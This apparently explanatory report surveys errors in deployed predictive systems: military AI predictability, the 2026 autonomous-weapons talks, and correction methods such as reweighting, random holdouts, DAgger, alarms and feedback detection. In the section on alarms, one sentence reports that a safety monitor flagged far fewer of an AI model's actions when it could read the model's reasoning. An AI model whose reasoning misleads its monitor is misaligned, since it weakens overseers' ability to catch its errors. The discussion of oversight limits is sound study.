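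Human approval works better where people can recognise a wrong answer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force official Luke Cropsey argues that with narrow uses, operators still have a good sense of what results should look like and can check them. Such checks could expose an error like the one in the 2021 targeting test, where most of the answers were wrong, but they are less likely to catch a rare error.

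Unpredictability also makes it harder to assign blame. Spazian and colleagues note that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated. But all autonomous systems fail sometimes, so anyone who deploys one can anticipate some kind of harm. They call this the "known unknowns" paradox. Holland Michel called dealing with such failures "a fundamental task for the international community" in UNIDIR's announcement of his 2021 report.

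On November 21, 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 countries party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate". Most states favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among those reluctant. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Julien Thoni, the conference president, said the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can regulate.

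If predictability is going to help draw that line, the drafters will need a way to assess it. *The Black Box, Unlocked* recommended developing standard measures, according to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, although Spazian and colleagues doubt that any measure could apply universally. Even with an agreed measure, governments might disagree about the limit. In remarks from 2016, IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* expected states to differ over how much unpredictability and risk to accept, but insisted on a ban on autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads.

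## Tests of methods for detecting and correcting the errors

Restricting how a system is used limits the damage from an error but does not correct it. Correction requires a method suited to the error's cause, and researchers have tested most of these methods far more in simulation than in deployed systems.

### Weighting records by the chance of observing them

Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, and an officer finds a crime on one visit in ten. Over 1,000 days the department sends the officer to area A 800 times and to area B 200 times. The records will show about 80 crimes in A and 20 in B. Dividing each count by the area's probability of being patrolled on a given day gives 80/0.8 = 100 and 20/0.2 = 100, so the corrected counts are equal. Survey statisticians have used this correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952 for samples in which some people were more likely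 to be picked than others.

Ensign and colleagues use a variant that discards records instead of weighting them. When the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball from the urn and keeps the record only if that ball belongs to the other area. It therefore keeps 20% of A's 80 records and 80% of B's 20, which is 16 from each. This discards about two thirds of the data, but the method changes only the program's inputs, so a police force could apply it to a commercial program without seeing the code.

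In the Oakland simulations, the uncorrected urn model sent nearly all patrols to the busiest region, while the corrected model appeared to settle at the right share, 56.7%. With the same correction, PredPol's algorithm produced shares that fluctuated around the right value but still varied a good deal from one simulated year to the next. The correction must exclude residents' reports, because those do not depend on where officers patrol.

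The method is least reliable in rarely patrolled areas. B's corrected figure in the example is based on 20 crimes and is about twice as noisy as A's. If B received only 10 patrols in 1,000 days, there would be a 35% chance of recording no crime there, and weighting would leave that count at zero. If B were never patrolled, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. A department using the method must therefore guarantee every area a minimum share of patrols.

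The correction also works only if officers notice crime equally well everywhere. If they stop twice as many people per patrol in A and so record twice as many offences, the corrected figures will still show A as twice as dangerous. The correction also doesn't account for crimes that patrols prevented, and the Los Angeles trial suggests that patrols prevent some.

Like the department that never patrols B, a lender with a fixed cut-off gets no data on the cases it excludes, because applicants below the cut-off never receive loans. Lenders have long tried to guess the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested a new version of this method against data from a randomised trial that represented the whole population of borrowers. The guessed outcomes improved the scoring model only modestly. Correcting how the lender evaluated its models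 helped more, and using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

### Acting at random on a few cases

The trial data were valuable because they contained outcomes that ordinary lending never produces. A bank can keep producing them by exploring, which means overriding its model in a small random share of cases. Suppose the model rejects 5,000 applicants, the bank lends to a random 5% of them anyway, and 125 of those 250 repay. Each of the 250 represents 20 rejected applicants, so about 2,500 of the 5,000 would have repaid. Reweighting now works because every applicant had some chance of a loan.

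In the example, exploration leads to 125 defaults. *JUBILEE* (2026) measured the cost of exploration in a simulation of debt collection. Choosing actions at random in 8% of decisions over nine months lowered the collection policy's score by about half a percent, or roughly $1.50 per decision. The comparison did not cover the effect on cash finally collected.

In lending, the experiment requires the bank to give loans to people it expects to default, and a default hurts the borrower as well as the bank. The bank can limit this harm by keeping the loans small. It can also explore only just below the cut-off, but then it learns nothing about applicants further down. Refusing loans also harms people who would have repaid. They made up half of the refused applicants in the example, which nobody would have discovered without the experiment.

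In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose withholding risk scores for a random group of patients, whom doctors would treat by ordinary good practice. They would fit the next version of the score only to data from that group. Patients who had a score but went untreated would not be a suitable substitute, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated.

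Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout contains about 10,000 women. A smaller holdout would make the new score too inaccurate, and a larger one would leave too many women without it. Their figures imply 15 to 35 extra cases among the women held out, and 600 to 1,200 fewer cases among the others than if there were no score. (The ranges are wide because the paper gives two slightly different rates for care without the score.) They had no access to the original patient data and estimated the score's accuracy from synthetic data.

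They also prove that in large populations, holdouts lead to less harm than never updating the score or updating it on patients whose treatment it has already influenced. They count only the harm that a perfectly accurate score would have avoided. If the population grows eightfold, this harm can grow only fourfold with holdouts and suitably frequent updates, but it grows at least eightfold with either alternative. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually and that a more accurate score always leads to better care.

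A patient in a holdout set, whose care is not guided by the risk score, may want to know why her doctor did not use the best available information. Drug trials usually rest on equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better, but a hospital that already relies on a score cannot claim to be uncertain about whether using it is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. They reply that without a holdout the score will become less accurate for everyone, and that patients in the holdout keep access to every treatment. Two of them, Aslett and Liley, had helped to propose holdouts, but the paper does not defend their use in every setting.

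Chislett and colleagues contrast two scores. Scotland's SPARRA predicts emergency admission within a year, and family doctors treat it as one consideration among many, so withholding it does little immediate harm. Epic's sepsis model updates every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, and a missed warning could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues call withholding that score from a holdout group a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. Where going without a score is dangerous, a wrong score is generally dangerous too, so holdouts can't be used where errors do the most harm.

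Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers are seldom representative, and the new score would be worse for the groups that didn't volunteer. Chislett and colleagues see some merit in holding out whole hospitals or districts chosen at random. Everyone in one place would then receive the same care, but chance would determine which care each place received.

### Retraining that allows for the system's own effect

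If an operator knew how strongly its forecasts affect outcomes, it could subtract the effect and would not need to hold anyone out. Hardt demonstrates this with the video example, in which each forecast equals the video's merit plus e times the last forecast. Successive forecasts of 0, 10 and 15 minutes give e = 5/10 = 0.5 and a merit of 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes. The platform can then immediately forecast 20 minutes, where the forecasts would eventually settle, or rank videos by merit. The subtraction works even when the forecasts would grow without limit. At e = 1.2, the third forecast is 22 minutes, and the merit is again 22 − 1.2 × 10 = 10 minutes.

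The method fails if outside conditions change between the two rounds. Suppose the video becomes more topical and its merit rises from 10 to 12. The forecasts are then 0, 10 and 17, from which the platform would calculate that e is 0.7 and jump to 33 minutes, when the correct resting point is 24. The platform can't tell an outside change from its system's own effect in such a record, which is the identification problem that hospitals face.

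Kehrenberg and colleagues sort methods for performative prediction by how much the operator knows about the response to a deployed model. An operator who can simulate that response well can retrain in the simulation as often as necessary and deploy only the final model. Other operators must estimate the response from real deployments, and their estimates will have some error. Many methods aim for a stable model because an optimal one is much harder to find.

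Retraining a model until its scores stabilize can be a poor goal. In an example adapted from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a patient has a 50% risk of illness without treatment and 10% with it, and the chance of treatment equals the model's risk score. Retraining settles at a score of 36%, which is accurate because 36% of such patients do fall ill. But doctors now treat patients whose risk without treatment is 50% as though it were 36%.

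There is little evidence from real systems. In 2022 Taori and Hashimoto observed that most experiments in the field used simple models and artificial data, because real human reactions are hard to reproduce. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses real records of job training that officials assigned with the help of predictions, but it uses them to illustrate mathematical limits on learning, not to test a retraining method on new jobseekers. One of its results is that the more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from it.

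An operator who knows the route of a feedback loop can sometimes block it. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations to keep them out of later training data. For loops that cannot be blocked, Taori and Hashimoto tested a repair. They let a language model overfit, or match its training text unusually closely, so that its most likely outputs resembled random samples from that text. This made toxicity and repetition much more stable over successive rounds, even with the search method that had been unstable before.

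### Training on the system's own mistakes

Far more practical evidence supports DAgger, the method from Ross and colleagues in which an expert corrects the model in situations that the model's own actions led to. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, because a poor model gets into situations that a better one would never reach. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros., and was competitive with the best available methods at reading handwriting.

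DAgger keeps errors growing in proportion to the length of a task, rather than its square, only if experts can recover quickly from a mistake. If one wrong move ruins the rest of the task, the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method can do better in such worst cases, even if it can query the expert at any time. Foster and colleagues found other conditions under which plain imitation already avoids quadratic growth. DAgger should therefore help most where mistakes are common but reversible.

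Many robot tasks are like that. In recent versions, a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble, as in *DeMaVLA* (2026), where the robot folds clothes. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) and *Recova* (2026) tested such corrections on real robots, and *DreamVLA* (2026) tested DAgger on a simulated humanoid.

| Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pixel-UMI* | Average progress in folding a box and hanging a jacket | 6.8% | 79.8% after two rounds |
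| *Recova* | Average success across its tasks | 23.8% | 77.5% |
| *DreamVLA* | Success on each of four tasks | 0%, 51%, 59%, 0% | 30%, 54%, 62%, 7% after two rounds |

The gains on real robots are large, though they also reflect the extra data each round adds. The simulated humanoid improved a lot on one task but hardly at all on two others, where gains of three points in 100 attempts could easily be luck.

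The main drawback of these methods is how much of people's time they take. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) notes that even versions designed to need less human help still depend on it, and proposes that AI coding agents write the corrections. People are needed less as training goes on. In one of *Recova*'s tasks, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth, although seven episodes without a takeover are compatible with a true takeover rate as high as 35%. In a later session with four robots working at once, the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and a person was in control for 11% of the time.

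Corrections also contain the corrector's errors. *BEE* (2026) found that people correct a robot consistently in some directions of movement and erratically in others. Its method keeps the robot's movements close to the human's only in directions where the corrections agree, and it succeeded in 91% of attempts, compared with 58% for the better of two rival methods. Mistakes that nobody corrects are a harder problem. *DeMaVLA* records corrections only while the operator is in control, so errors the operator misses never become training examples. Its developers use the falling rate of takeovers to judge when to stop collecting data, but that rate would also fall if operators became less attentive.

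### Alarms, abstention and handover

Retraining takes time, but a system may have to deal with a misinterpretation immediately. An out-of-distribution detector compares each new input with the training data and issues a warning if they differ too much. A system can also abstain when its confidence is low and hand the case to a person.

Both methods trade missed errors against false alarms. Suppose a system misreads 100 of 10,000 scenes, and its alarm catches 80% of those but also goes off for 5% of the other 9,900. The alarm will go off 575 times, correctly in 80 cases, and miss 20 misreadings. A stricter threshold would give reviewers fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

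Some misinterpretations go undetected because the data look normal. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia were well represented in the hospital records, but the model misinterpreted their survival. A system's confidence can also be misleading, as it was in the Air Force targeting test. A separate monitor helps only if the first system's mistake does not mislead it too. Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning.

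A model's low confidence is some evidence that its answer is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model was unsure. The model was wrong on 76 and right on 46, so 38% of these warnings were false. This figure does not include errors that the model made confidently.

When reviewers saw the model's suggestions, they adopted 61% of the wrong ones and 77% of the right ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 29% of the time. The questions handed over were the hardest for the model, and people found them hard too. If developers use the reviewers' answers as human labels for retraining, the model will be trained on many of its own errors that reviewers accepted.

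People may not notice that they have missed something. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 participants who supervised AI agents writing code with hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misinterpreted the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. An operator could not have used the participants' confidence to decide which work needed a second look.

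The amount of review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, most likely because the second better identified which of its answers were wrong. For a car, even a perfect warning can come too late to help. In Tempe, the alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact.

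### Finding a loop that nobody suspected

A large company may run many models that feed into one another, and there may be no engineer who knows every route by which a model's prediction can affect its later predictions. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, found a way to detect this feedback without knowing its route. The operator adds a little random noise to each prediction and checks whether the next predictions are correlated with the noise. Because the noise is random, only feedback can produce such a correlation.

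In the video example, the platform might raise half of its forecasts by one minute and lower the other half by one, at random. If the next forecasts for the two halves differ by one minute on average, e is 0.5. The uncertainty in that estimate is roughly

natural variation / (size of the noise × √number of cases)

If natural variation is 5 minutes and the noise is 1 minute, the estimate has a standard error of 0.5 with 100 videos, which is too large to be useful here, and 0.05 with 10,000. Larger noise also makes the estimate more precise, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that it makes the published predictions worse.

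Wager and colleagues tried the method on logs from a search engine's deployed classifier, which engineers were about to connect to other predictive systems. They planted feedback in about half of some 100,000 records, using rules that broke the method's assumptions, and the method still recovered the general shape of the effect. The pilot shows that the method can find a loop of realistic size in realistic data, but it did not uncover a previously unknown loop in a deployed system.

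The method misses feedback that raises every prediction by the same amount, because both halves then rise equally. It also compares each prediction only with the next one, so a loan that takes three years to default would need a much longer test.

| Method | What the operator must know in advance | Can it reveal an unknown loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | How likely the system was to observe each case | No |
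| Retraining that models the system's effect | The form of the response, or enough to estimate it | Rarely, since outside changes can look the same |
| DAgger | That the system's actions change its later inputs | It exposes the resulting mistakes, but not their cause |
| Alarms and abstention | What normal inputs or reliable answers look like | Only if the loop produces unusual inputs or low confidence |
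| Random holdouts | Which people or places the system can influence | Yes, if its influence stays out of the holdout |
| Random noise | Where predictions leave the system, and when to look for an effect | Yes, if the effect varies with the prediction |

The condition on holdouts is easily broken. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that doctors who use a score may learn which factors raise or lower it and apply the same reasoning to patients in the holdout, who have no score. The two groups would then look alike, and the hospital might conclude that the score had no effect. A hospital with enough doctors could prevent this by assigning some of them only to patients in the holdout.
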